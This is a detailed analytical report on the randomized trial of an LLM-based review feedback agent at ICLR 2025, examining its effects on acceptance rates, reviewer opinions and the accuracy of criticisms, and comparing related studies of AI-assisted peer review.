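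### Did more papers get in?

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that this 1.5-point difference is not statistically significant and conclude that feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. Zou and Thakkar add that the result is consistent with the agent's purpose.

"Not significant" is weaker than "no effect", however. If the 11,553 papers were split into three equal arms, there were about 3,851 papers with no selected reviews and 7,702 with at least one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, in percentage points, is then

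1.5 ± 1.96 × √(30.8 × 69.2 / 3,851 + 32.3 × 67.7 / 7,702) = 1.5 ± 1.8

or about −0.3 to +3.3 (our arithmetic). Among the 7,702 papers, that is anything from about 20 fewer acceptances to about 250 more. The data are compatible with no effect, but they fit a modest increase somewhat better.

The results on scores make the upper end of that interval less plausible. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) fitted a statistical model to decisions at ICLR 2024 and 2025 and found that a paper's average rating strongly predicted acceptance. We calculate from this model that an extra 0.03 points would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 52.5%, and by less if the paper was already likely to be accepted or rejected. A 3-percentage-point increase in acceptance across all papers would therefore need some cause besides higher ratings, such as area chairs finding the longer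 rebuttals more persuasive.

Even if the difference is real, giving feedback on every review would not necessarily raise ICLR's overall acceptance rate. If the conference aims to accept roughly the same share of papers each year, papers compete with one another. Some of the gain for papers with reviews selected for feedback could have come about because papers without them lost places.

The team could have narrowed the interval by adjusting for reviewers' initial scores, given before any feedback arrived. Those scores explain much of the variation in acceptance, so adjusting for them would make a small effect easier to detect. Results for borderline papers would also be informative, because a better discussion is unlikely to change the outcome for a paper that every reviewer wants to reject.

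### How few reviews the feedback changed

The acceptance comparison was also insensitive because most reviews of the papers in the feedback group stayed the same. The table gives averages for papers with at least one selected review:

| Reviews per paper (our arithmetic) | Average |
|---|---|
| All reviews | 3.9 |
| Selected for feedback | 2.9 |
| Received feedback | 2.5 |
| Updated after feedback | 0.65 |
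| Updated because of feedback | 0.4 |

The last row uses the earlier estimate that feedback caused about 3,250 updates. A typical paper in this comparison had about four reviews, and the chance that feedback had caused a reviewer to revise at least one of them was less than 50%.

If each revision caused by feedback raised a paper's chance of acceptance by two percentage points, a large effect for a few extra sentences, the expected difference in acceptance rate between the two sets of papers would be only about 0.8 points. That is less than half of the interval's margin of error. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each revision would have had to change the chance of acceptance by about six points.

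Comparing only the "all" and "none" arms would have made the contrast stronger, with feedback causing about 0.56 revisions per paper in the "all" arm. But because this comparison would use fewer papers, we calculate that the test would be only about 16% more sensitive.

The average acceptance rate could also stay the same while individual decisions changed. Clearer criticism might expose a serious flaw in one paper, making it less likely to be accepted, and help another paper's authors correct a misunderstanding, making that paper more likely to be accepted. These effects could cancel out in the average.

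### When a model helps write the review

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an observational study of the previous year's conference, found larger effects from a different use of language models. It used GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, to identify reviews probably written with a model's help, and estimated that these made up at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews.

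AI-assisted reviews gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper. Papers with exactly one AI-assisted review were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers with none. Each was matched to a paper with the same number of reviews and identical scores on all but one of them. The difference in acceptance was 4.9 points for papers whose other reviews put them near the threshold.

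These estimates are less reliable than those from a randomized comparison, because reviewers chose whether to use a model, and those who did may already have been more lenient. Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that the acceptance result for borderline papers could lose statistical significance if a hidden factor shifted the odds of which paper in a pair got the AI-assisted review from 50:50 to only 52:48.

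Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in ratings when they combined ICLR 2024 and 2025. For most papers, ratings were about 0.25 points higher in reviews with signs of AI assistance. The gap was larger for the small share of papers that showed such signs themselves. It was concentrated among weak papers and nearly disappeared for papers that another reviewer had rated 5 or above. When the researchers had GPT-4o write whole reviews without human help, its ratings of ICLR 2025 papers averaged at least 1.6 points above those of human reviewers. Reviewers who let a model draft their text may therefore have picked up part of its tendency to give higher ratings.

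The Review Feedback Agent had less opportunity to influence scores in this way because reviewers had submitted them before it ran. The trial's near-zero effect on ratings is therefore compatible with the higher ratings in both observational studies.

The two studies' acceptance results are harder to tell apart. Each paper in the matched study's AI-assisted group had one review that a model had helped to write, while papers in the trial had an average of 0.4 reviews that changed because of feedback. If each of those changes had raised acceptance by 3.1 points, as in the matched study, the difference in the trial would have been about 1.3 points (our arithmetic), close to the observed 1.5.

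## What did reviewers think of the suggestions?

The best evidence of what reviewers thought comes from Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers and interviewed nine of them. On average, these reviewers found the suggestions relevant and were willing to use such a tool again, but they were lukewarm about its usefulness. The 26.6% update rate doesn't measure reviewers' opinions of the agent, because people can follow advice even if they find it tedious, or ignore it even if they find it sensible.

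### Who took part

Chen and colleagues recruited reviewers through university mailing lists, posts on X and the Chinese social network Rednote, and flyers at the conference in Singapore. The survey ran from January to May 2025, so respondents were recalling feedback from roughly two to seven months earlier. The team collected 92 responses and excluded 41 that were incomplete or came from ineligible people. Respondents received a £5 voucher, and interviewees received another £10 for a 20- to 30-minute conversation.

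Of the 51 respondents, 88% were men and about two-thirds were under 35. All nine interviewees were men. Only five respondents were researchers with doctorates. Another 19 were PhD students, and the rest had completed or were studying for a master's (20) or bachelor's degree (7). Even so, 29 respondents had reviewed more than 20 papers.

Respondents had to have used the feedback tool to qualify, but the paper doesn't describe any check that they had. One interviewee may have been thinking of a different tool. He complained that the AI's summaries often left out important details, but the Review Feedback Agent didn't write summaries.

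### How they rated the suggestions

In the survey, reviewers rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Chen and colleagues tested whether each average differed from the neutral score of 4. We calculated the confidence intervals below from their averages and standard deviations.

| Statement, shortened | Mean | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
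| I considered revising my review | 4.59 | 4.14 to 5.04 |
| The feedback was relevant | 4.51 | 4.05 to 4.97 |
| I would use such a tool in future | 4.49 | 4.05 to 4.93 |
| The feedback was inappropriate | 4.39 | 3.97 to 4.81 |
| The feedback was useful in peer review | 4.24 | 3.77 to 4.71 |
| The feedback was actionable | 4.22 | 3.73 to 4.71 |
| It improved my performance in peer review | 4.22 | 3.68 to 4.76 |
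| I felt less ownership | 3.94 | 3.43 to 4.45 |
| The feedback was constructive | 3.88 | 3.45 to 4.31 |
| I felt less accountable for my review | 3.63 | 3.16 to 4.10 |

Only the first three averages are significantly above neutral, and only slightly. With ten tests, some results can reach significance by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, would require a p-value below 0.005. The smallest here is 0.012, so none of the three would pass.

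The differences between statements are also uncertain. Only relevance is significantly above neutral, but its average is only about a quarter of a point from that for usefulness, and this doesn't show that reviewers rated the two differently. The interval for usefulness runs from slightly below neutral to more than half a point above it. Still, the intervals make strong enthusiasm unlikely, at least among people like these respondents.

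The average rating for inappropriate feedback is surprisingly high, slightly above those for usefulness and actionability, and 14 people agreed or strongly agreed that the tool had given inappropriate feedback. But the statement is ambiguous. Some respondents may have meant that a suggestion was rude or patronizing, and others only that it didn't fit their comment.

The survey found no sign that the suggestions made reviewers feel less responsible for their reviews. This is reassuring, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

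### What made reviewers revise or decline

Of the 51 respondents, 40 (78.4%) agreed with the statement "I considered revising my review after receiving feedback", and 29 (56.9%) said they had revised it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a substantial gap between intention and action, but considering a revision is weaker than intending to make one. Some of those who considered revising but didn't may have read the suggestions and reasonably decided that their review was fine.

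Those who revised mostly added detail or clarified their wording. One reported making "some language changes, but not my decisions", which is what the organizers wanted. In the interviews, a PhD student said the tool had prompted him to suggest solutions or extra experiments to authors. He also said its suggestions included being polite, which is a rare sign that it addressed tone.

Eleven of the respondents who hadn't revised gave a reason. Most of the reasons quoted in the paper concern the quality of the advice:

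- One reviewer wrote that the tool had failed to recognize the action the review already proposed, and had suggested unhelpful ones.
- Another found requests for actionable items "somewhat redundant".
- A third thought the original comment was already strong and logical enough.
- A fourth had received only suggestions about expression.

Another reviewer, the PhD student who had praised the tool in his interview, gave "laziness" as a possible reason for not revising. He mentioned having three or four papers to review, so he may have revised one review and left another alone. Either way, his decision not to revise is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

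Complaints about generic advice were the most consistent theme in the interviews. One reviewer compared the feedback to a checklist, and another said that if the tool was going to ask for more detail, it should "tell me how". A third, who had asked authors to add an experiment, remembered being advised to ask why they hadn't already done it. The feedback email that the researchers reproduce contains a similar suggestion. The reviewer had proposed testing a more popular family of language models, and the agent advised asking the authors why they had chosen the one they used. This would have given the authors another question to answer without making the reviewer's request any clearer.

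The suggestions were generic partly because of the rule against adding new criticisms. A system that follows this rule strictly can suggest that a reviewer add a specific example but can't supply one. The tool had the text of the paper as well as the review, although one interviewee thought it could draw only on his review. It could therefore have been more specific about which section or table a vague comment might refer to.

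Timing was another obstacle. One interviewee said, "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." The agent ran only after reviewers submitted their reviews, so it could not influence their first judgement, but its advice arrived when the job felt finished. A tool that checks drafts, as REVAS does, would avoid that problem but could influence reviewers before they had settled on their scores.

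The same interviewee disliked being corrected at all. He called the AI "a critic" and suspected that senior reviewers would be even less receptive. More experienced reviewers did tend to revise somewhat less (ρ = −0.30), which gives his suspicion some support. Chen and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers were more confident in their first judgements. They may also have written clearer reviews that needed less work. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart because they didn't examine the reviews.

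### Better reviews from a tool that didn't feel useful

Chen and colleagues describe their main finding as a paradox. Reviewers acknowledged that the suggestions made their reviews clearer, more specific or more actionable, yet didn't consider the tool particularly helpful. One interviewee said that he didn't think it was "very useful" but that it had helped him polish his review.

The researchers attribute this to reviewers seeing their job as judging a paper's novelty, rigour and contribution, so help with wording addresses a part they find fairly easy. Some also felt that extra detail could wait until the rebuttal, when authors might ask for it. To these reviewers, a request to elaborate felt like pressure to justify a judgement they had already made.

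This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the interviews. If reviewers in general thought the tool improved their work without being useful, they should have rated it higher for improvement than for usefulness in the survey. The average ratings were almost identical, at 4.22 for improvement and 4.24 for usefulness. The medians fit the explanation slightly better, at 5 for improvement and 4 for usefulness. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research that found reading the manuscript and drafting the review to be the hardest stages of reviewing, but this only partly supports their explanation, because drafting includes finding the right words.

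A simpler explanation is that the reviewer does the extra work and the author gets most of the benefit. A reviewer who already knows which part of Figure 2 is confusing gains nothing by writing it down, but the author may learn exactly what to fix. Reviewers could then honestly rate the tool as not very useful to them even if it was working as intended. Their opinions would be a poor measure of how much authors benefited. They would still matter to a conference, because volunteers who don't find a tool useful will probably stop reading its emails.

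Interviewees mostly wanted help with reading. They suggested summaries of the paper, searches for related work, and background on standard benchmarks when a paper was outside their field. One wanted a tool to trace an idea back through 10 or 20 years of citations to check whether it was new. Interviewees generally wanted people to make the final judgement. The organizers had taken a similar approach, but they used the agent after reviewers had finished reading.

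### Do the uptake figures show that reviewers found it helpful?

The survey only partly supports the view, held by Thakkar and colleagues and by Zou and Thakkar in their blog post, that the uptake figures are a sign that many reviewers found the feedback helpful. Survey respondents reported revising about twice as often as recipients in the trial did, but on average they rated the feedback's usefulness barely above neutral. A reviewer may act on a suggestion only because adding a sentence is easier than arguing with an official email.

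Reviewers did not change almost three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback, but this does not show that they disagreed with the suggestions. Some may have run out of time or never opened the message, and others may have agreed with a suggestion but thought it too minor to act on.

Chen and colleagues had the data to check whether survey respondents who revised their reviews also rated the tool more highly, but they don't report this comparison. If those who revised gave higher ratings, the trial's update rate would be a reasonable, though rough, measure of approval. If the two groups gave similar ratings, it would mostly measure diligence or spare time.

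The sample is also a weak basis for estimating what all recipients thought. Chen and colleagues note that reviewers sceptical of AI may not have taken part, which would make the ratings too favourable. People with complaints may also have been more likely to respond, which would make the ratings too harsh. Even if the respondents were unusually engaged, they weren't necessarily more satisfied. The interviews are better evidence of which complaints existed than of how common they were.

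A few inconsistencies in the paper call for some extra caution. Nearly half of participants revised their reviews according to the discussion, but the figure in the results is 56.9%. The interviewees are six PhD students, two early-career researchers and a master's student in the text, but the table lists five PhD students and an undergraduate. The reproduced email is dated December 2024, although the agent stopped sending feedback on 12 November. These inconsistencies don't change the overall finding that reviewers mildly approved of the suggestions but often complained about generic advice.

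### The promised survey

Zou had promised a survey of authors and area chairs as well as reviewers. A search up to October 2026 found no published results, and it's unclear whether ICLR sent the survey. The results post by Zou and Thakkar doesn't mention it.

The study by Chen and colleagues fills only part of this gap because it covers only reviewers. No comparable evidence turned up on whether authors found the revised reviews easier to answer or area chairs found them more useful for making decisions.

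### Published criticism

The missing survey is central to the most detailed public criticism of the trial, Yoshitomo Matsubara's blog post *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent*. Matsubara was sympathetic to the idea and had proposed something similar to the organizers of other conferences. People had also advised him to reuse ICLR's system at venues where he helps out. He praised the team for publishing its prompts and example code, but thought the evaluation was too weak to support many of the preprint's conclusions.

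He first objects that the preprint contains no feedback from the people who wrote, received or relied on the reviews. He argues that without positive feedback from at least some of them, it is difficult to claim that the suggestions improved review quality. He also points out that asking reviewers could have shown why 73.4% of the reviews that received suggestions stayed the same.

This is a fair objection to the preprint's claim that the feedback increased satisfaction, but it goes a little too far on quality. The blind comparison of original and revised reviews is flawed but still gives some evidence of improvement, and users' opinions have biases of their own. His question was still worth asking, as the later survey shows. Many of its respondents had revised their reviews and might have counted as successes in the trial's figures, but as a group they were much less enthusiastic than those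 figures suggest.

Matsubara's other main objection is that many findings depend on a language model's decisions, and that the paper doesn't discuss how accurate those decisions were. He is right about the live reliability tests and the 2,692 reviews that Thakkar and colleagues called well written. The objection is weaker for the count of incorporated suggestions, which the team checked against human labels. He was commenting on the first version of the preprint, which may have differed.

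He advised organizers to read the preprint before adopting the system and to consider models with publicly available weights, so that they wouldn't have to send papers to an outside company. He also advised them to ask authors, reviewers and area chairs for their views if they repeat the experiment.

A search found no reply from the ICLR team, though one may exist. Zou discussed reactions to his work more generally in *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), an interview published by Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute. Asked how the scientific community had responded, he described "tremendous interest and curiosity" and said that the ICLR experiment had shown improvements in review quality and reviewer engagement. He added that many conferences and journals were now exploring similar uses of language models. He didn't mention the survey or any criticism of the trial.

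## Did the suggestions make criticisms more correct?

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether criticisms were true of the papers. They counted revisions, words added and suggestions incorporated, and asked two researchers which version of a review they preferred. A reviewer could do well on all of these measures by describing a nonexistent flaw in detail, with a page number.

The trial therefore can't directly show whether the suggestions made criticisms more correct. The agent's instructions and the published revisions give some idea of how the suggestions could have changed accuracy, and other researchers have measured accuracy separately from a review's other qualities.

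### How detail can help or hurt

Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper's "baselines are weak", meaning that the authors compared their method only with poor alternatives. The agent asks which stronger methods are missing. In this invented case the paper's comparisons are fine, so the reviewer is wrong, but the request could lead to very different results:

- The reviewer names a method from memory. The authors reply that it is already in their Table 4, and the reviewer drops the point.
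- The reviewer opens the results table to see what is missing, finds the strongest method there, and deletes the comment before the authors see it.
- The reviewer names a method that solves a different problem, and adds a citation. The area chair doesn't know the method and takes the comment for a serious objection.

Only the reviewer who checked the table made the review itself more accurate. The authors could easily correct the reviewer who relied on memory, but the correction would help only if that reviewer read it. ICLR 2025 reviewers joined the discussion in only about half of cases.

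Detail also gives a careful reviewer more chances to be wrong. A reviewer who says that a paper leaves out a named method has to be right that the method applies to the problem, performs well, was available when the authors did the work, and is missing from the paper. If each of these four claims has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 81% (our arithmetic). The reviewer who expanded the complaint about interpolation, for example, added several claims about two earlier papers, and Thakkar and colleagues don't report checking them.

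### How little of the system aimed at truth

Only one of the four faults the agent checked for concerned whether the reviewer was right. The agent rarely flagged that fault because it had to be certain and quote the paper under review. Thakkar and colleagues set this requirement because they "did not tolerate any hallucinations".

Their caution was reasonable. If the agent had wrongly told a busy reviewer that the paper answered an objection, the reviewer might have deleted a valid criticism, and nobody would have noticed because the authors would never have seen it. But the rule also meant that the agent probably left many false criticisms alone, and reviewers had no reason to treat the lack of a correction as confirmation.

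Thakkar and colleagues could have reported how many of the agent's suggestions about misreadings reviewers incorporated, but they didn't. The judge that checked for incorporated suggestions also had to label those about misreadings.

Even that incorporation rate would be hard to interpret. Feedback on a misreading is usually phrased as a question, such as whether Figure 5 answers the reviewer's concern, so there may be no proposed wording to incorporate. Often the best response would be to delete the comment, but the judge's instructions don't mention deletion, so it's unclear whether the judge would have counted that as a success. Deleting a false criticism would also shorten the review, which would count against the feedback in the trial's comparison of length.

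A more useful figure would be how often reviewers withdrew or corrected a false complaint after the agent pointed to the relevant passage. Someone would also have to check that the passage answered the complaint.

### The Llama question

Thakkar and colleagues published the reworded question about Llama as an example of feedback on a misreading. After the agent pointed out that Table 3 had results for Llama 2-7B, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama3 on the Alpaca dataset.

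The original question misleadingly suggested that the paper had no Llama results. The revised question doesn't, so the review became more accurate in that limited sense.

It's less clear whether the reviewer accepted the correction. They may have wanted results for Llama3 all along and worded the question badly. Or they may have missed Table 3, then asked for something else when they learned that the authors had already done what they wanted. In that case the feedback corrected a mistake but left the authors with another experiment to run. The agent made this more likely by inviting the reviewer to say what the current results didn't cover. It could instead have suggested only that the reviewer delete the question if the table answered it.

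The preprint gives no way to tell which explanation is right, but the judge could have counted the revision as incorporated either way. An expert with access to the paper could at least have said whether the existing results were enough to support its claims, and so whether the new request was reasonable.

### A disagreement rewritten as a request

The team's example about graph neural networks has a different problem. A paper assumed that most of these models work better when linked items are alike, and the reviewer gave exceptions. The sample feedback was to ask the authors for evidence instead.

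The sample feedback doesn't mention a weakness in the reviewer's argument, which is that a few exceptions don't disprove a claim about what usually happens. Feedback aimed at correctness might have prompted the reviewer to test the objection by checking whether the exceptions were common enough to undermine the assumption, or whether a comparison across many datasets existed.

A request for evidence can't be false, so following the sample advice would prevent a mistaken claim. But it would also remove the reviewer's evidence, which the authors could have checked and an area chair could have weighed. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to count both false claims and the true criticisms that reviewers deleted or weakened. If they counted only false claims, this revision could never look worse than the original, even if the reviewer had been right.

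This example comes from the agent's instructions, not the trial, so it doesn't show that any reviewer received such advice. Asking a question is sometimes the right choice, such as when a reviewer doubts a paper's novelty but has no expertise in the field.

### How often are review comments wrong?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured correctness directly. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers could also read the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web.

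For each criticism, a scientist first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
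|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

These figures are averages across papers. To pass all three criteria, a criticism needed the highest significance rating. About 8% of criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers were wrong or unclear, compared with 21% from the lowest-rated. The scientists chose the best and worst reviewers after judging the individual criticisms, so part of that gap results from how they chose them.

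The AI reviewers are the more useful comparison for ICLR. The researchers instructed them to state a main point and support it with quotations and comments, so their criticisms were about as specific as review comments can be. But all three were correct less often than the top-rated human reviewer. GPT-5.2 gave enough evidence more often than that reviewer, but about 14% of its criticisms were wrong or unclear.

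In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality paper had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution, and it quoted the paper as support. The expert replied that the paper describes this correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. The quotation could not show that the correction was missing, because that requires checking the whole paper.

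Of the experts' 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers, 37 described this kind of error and 54 described ignorance of a field's norms. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, so a factual check alone would not have caught the problem with this criticism. But the expert called it irrelevant because researchers at CERN keep those details internally and aren't expected to publish them.

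The study has limits as evidence about specificity. The scientists rated significance and evidence only for criticisms they had already judged correct, so the study didn't measure how well supported the false ones seemed. A criticism also had to be clearly stated to count as correct, so the ICLR agent could have raised scores on this measure by making true but confusing comments clearer, without correcting any false ones. The papers were in the natural and health sciences, and journals eventually published them, so the error rates may be quite different for machine-learning submissions.

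The scientists also often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two of them independently judged each of 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases. From the published counts, we calculate that both judged about 743 to be correct and only about 36 to be incorrect. In the other 129 or so, one accepted the criticism and the other didn't. When at least one scientist thought a criticism was wrong or unclear, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time.

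### Finding errors and avoiding them

Claim accuracy doesn't measure how many flaws a reviewer misses. A reviewer whose only comment is true but trivial gets a perfect score, even if they miss an error in the paper's main proof. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, tested error detection by planting mistakes in papers. They had built a system that wrote one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase of AAAI-26, another large AI conference.

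The test used 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A language model made 783 separate edits to their source files, each meant to introduce one flaw. The team then compared reviews from the full system, which used several stages and tools, with reviews from a single prompt. A language model also judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw.

| Type of flaw | Planted | Found by single prompt | Found by full system | Sampled flaws that both human checkers accepted |
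|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story (problem and claims) | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluation | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The last column suggests that some planted errors don't belong in a review. Two people inspected 35 of the flaws and agreed that only 22 were valid errors that a review should mention. They agreed that nine were too minor and disagreed about the other four. A reviewer who ignored some of the planted flaws may have shown good judgement. The result for correctness is the most convincing, because the checkers accepted nearly all the correctness flaws they sampled and the full system found about three-quarters of them.

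The benchmark didn't penalize false criticisms. A system that listed 50 objections, 49 of them wrong, would get full credit if the other one identified the planted flaw. The AAAI survey suggests that this omission matters in practice. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but they were also more likely to say that AI reviews contained technical errors of their own (a difference of 0.22 points).

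Those ratings are opinions, not checks against the papers. The two groups of respondents also differed. Authors gave about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews (our arithmetic). Still, the pattern resembles what Kim, Yoon and colleagues found using expert judges. In their study, the top-rated human reviewers made criticisms that were less significant than the AI reviewers' but more often correct.

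### What training did at the BMJ

An older trial of human reviewers measured both the rated quality of their reviews and how well they detected errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The training covered what editors wanted from reviews and how to appraise randomized trials.

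The researchers took three published papers, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into the set-up and reporting of the studies. Reviewers assessed one paper before training, another two or three months after it, and the last about six months later. Two editors scored each review for quality from 1 to 5, using a standard questionnaire, and two researchers separately counted the major errors that the reviewer had found. The results for the second paper were as follows:

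| | Self-taught package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality (1–5) | 2.85 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Major errors found (of nine) | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Recommended rejection | 92% | 84% | 76% |

Reviewers who used the package found nearly 50% more errors than the control group, but they still missed almost two-thirds of the errors. The rated quality of their reviews improved by 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to editors. The researchers had made the papers bad enough that rejection was the right recommendation.

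The workshop results show more clearly why it helps to measure both errors found and rated quality. The workshop raised the number of errors found by 0.83, a clear effect, but raised rated quality by only 0.16. The quality result (p = 0.025) would miss the usual Bonferroni threshold for three comparisons, about 0.017 by our arithmetic. If the researchers had measured only quality, they might have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

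Quality ratings moved in the same direction as error counts, so they may still be useful, but the trial shows that they can miss much of a change in error detection. Error counts were also more reliable. Agreement between the two raters was 0.91 for errors and 0.65 for quality, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The benefits faded, and by the last paper neither measure showed a significant difference after the researchers' adjustments, partly because reviewers without training had improved. Most participants had expected training to help them, including 82% of those who used the package and reviewed the second paper. Reviewers' confidence in a tool is weak evidence of how it affects their reviews, and so is their lack of enthusiasm for the ICLR suggestions.

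*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers. They most often noticed biased randomization, which was identified by over 60% of those who recommended rejection and under 40% of the rest. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper, so these counts could understate how many errors they could find.

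Other research on training suggests small effects at best. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes health research, concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the results varied a lot between trials. It counted feedback as training, which in those trials meant sending reviewers an editor's rating of their review.

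The ICLR suggestions were much more specific than a rating, and they arrived when reviewers could still use them. But the agent didn't teach reviewers how to find errors, and it was instructed not to add new criticisms. A full day of training in critical appraisal led reviewers to find less than one extra error out of nine, so requests for clearer wording probably didn't lead the ICLR reviewers to find many more.

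### Testing the agent with planted errors

A version of the BMJ trial would show whether the suggestions affect what reviewers find. Volunteers would review papers with planted errors and submit a first draft, and a random half would then receive the agent's feedback. Researchers would count the planted errors identified and the false criticisms made in each reviewer's first and final drafts. Any increase in errors found would probably come from reviewers rereading the paper, so a third group should receive only a reminder to reread it.

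Experts should check the planted errors before the trial starts, since the AAAI team's checkers rejected so many. The study would also need volunteers who knew that the papers were part of an experiment, as at the BMJ, because planting errors in live submissions could keep authors' papers out of the conference.

An easier test would need no reviewers. Researchers could take a paper that explains, for example, how its authors chose their training settings, and make a copy without that explanation. They would then give the agent each version with the same review, which complains that the settings are unexplained. The complaint would be false of the original and true of the copy, so a good agent would flag it only for the original.

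Repeating this with a few hundred passages would show how often the agent catches misreadings and how often it wrongly challenges a valid complaint. The ICLR team could then judge whether requiring certainty was too strict. A looser rule might have let the agent flag many more misreadings with few extra mistakes, or it might have caused the agent to mislead reviewers.

### Checking the revised comments

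Experts could also check the reviews ICLR already has. The obvious method is to give them random comments from the feedback and control groups, without saying which group each came from, and ask whether each comment is true of the paper. This would make full use of the randomization but be far too expensive.

Suppose that 15% of comments in the control group are false. The feedback caused extra revisions in about one in seven reviews, and if each of those removed a quarter of the review's false comments, the share in the feedback group would fall only to about 14.5%. A study would need more than 60,000 comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The scientists in the *Nature* study needed about seven minutes per judgement, so the work would take roughly 16,000 hours. (All of this is our arithmetic, and it treats comments as independent.)

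Language models could check the criticisms faster, but existing results give reasons for caution. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with experts about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than experts agreed with one another. By our calculation, a model that called every criticism correct would have done about as well, because experts rejected so few. The team's automated benchmark also seems to score some systems too highly. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three standards, compared with 60% for the experts, although the two sets of papers weren't quite the same.

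Studying only the complaints that the agent flagged as misreadings would be much easier. The team could run the agent on the first drafts of control reviews, find the complaints it would have flagged, and compare them with those it flagged in the feedback group. Experts would then check whether the final version of each review still contained a false complaint.

This comparison could be small. If 80% of flagged complaints were false and stayed in the control reviews, and the feedback led reviewers to correct one in five of those, about 120 complaints from each group would give the same 80% chance of detecting the effect. Checking all 240 at seven minutes each would take about 30 hours of expert time. The agent rarely flagged misreadings, but if one in 500 of its 69,836 items did so, there would be about 140 to study (our arithmetic). The experts' task would also be easier than in the *Nature*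 study, because they would have a particular passage to compare with each complaint.

Such a study would cover only the kind of mistake the agent was told to correct. To find out whether other suggestions improved accuracy, experts could take a sample of vague comments that reviewers had made more specific and compare the first and final versions, recording which claims the reviewer added, which of those were true, and whether any valid criticism had disappeared. They could do the same for revised control reviews to estimate roughly how much of the change to expect without the agent's advice, though the reviewers who chose to revise might differ between the groups.

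The experts should then read the rebuttals. If detail helps authors show where a reviewer is wrong, reviewers in the feedback group should admit more mistakes during the discussion, even if their reviews were no more accurate when authors first saw them. Counting only the criticisms that authors dispute would not be enough, because authors have a reason to call a damaging criticism a misunderstanding.

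## Did the suggestions make scores a better signal of paper quality?

The suggestions probably did not make scores a much better signal of paper quality, although Thakkar and colleagues did not test this. They found that average scores barely differed between the groups, but individual scores can become more or less reliable without changing the average. For decisions, it matters how closely scores track a paper's quality rather than the choice of reviewer.

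### A simple model of a review score

Suppose that every score is the sum of two parts:

score = paper quality + reviewer error

Quality is the part of a score that all possible reviewers of a paper would share. Error is the part particular to one reviewer, such as a harsh reading of the scale, a misunderstanding or an unusual taste in research. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. It ranges from 0, where scores carry no information about the paper, to 1, where all reviewers of a paper give it the same score.

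Conferences collect several scores per paper, which helps because independent errors partly cancel out. If one score has reliability *R*, the average of *k* scores has reliability

*k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

"Quality" here means only what reviewers agree on, so a reliable score can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the example of two committees that agree perfectly, but only because both choose papers by counting their references. Reliable scores also don't guarantee that the claims in reviews are accurate, because several reviewers can believe the same false criticism.

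### When two committees judge the same paper

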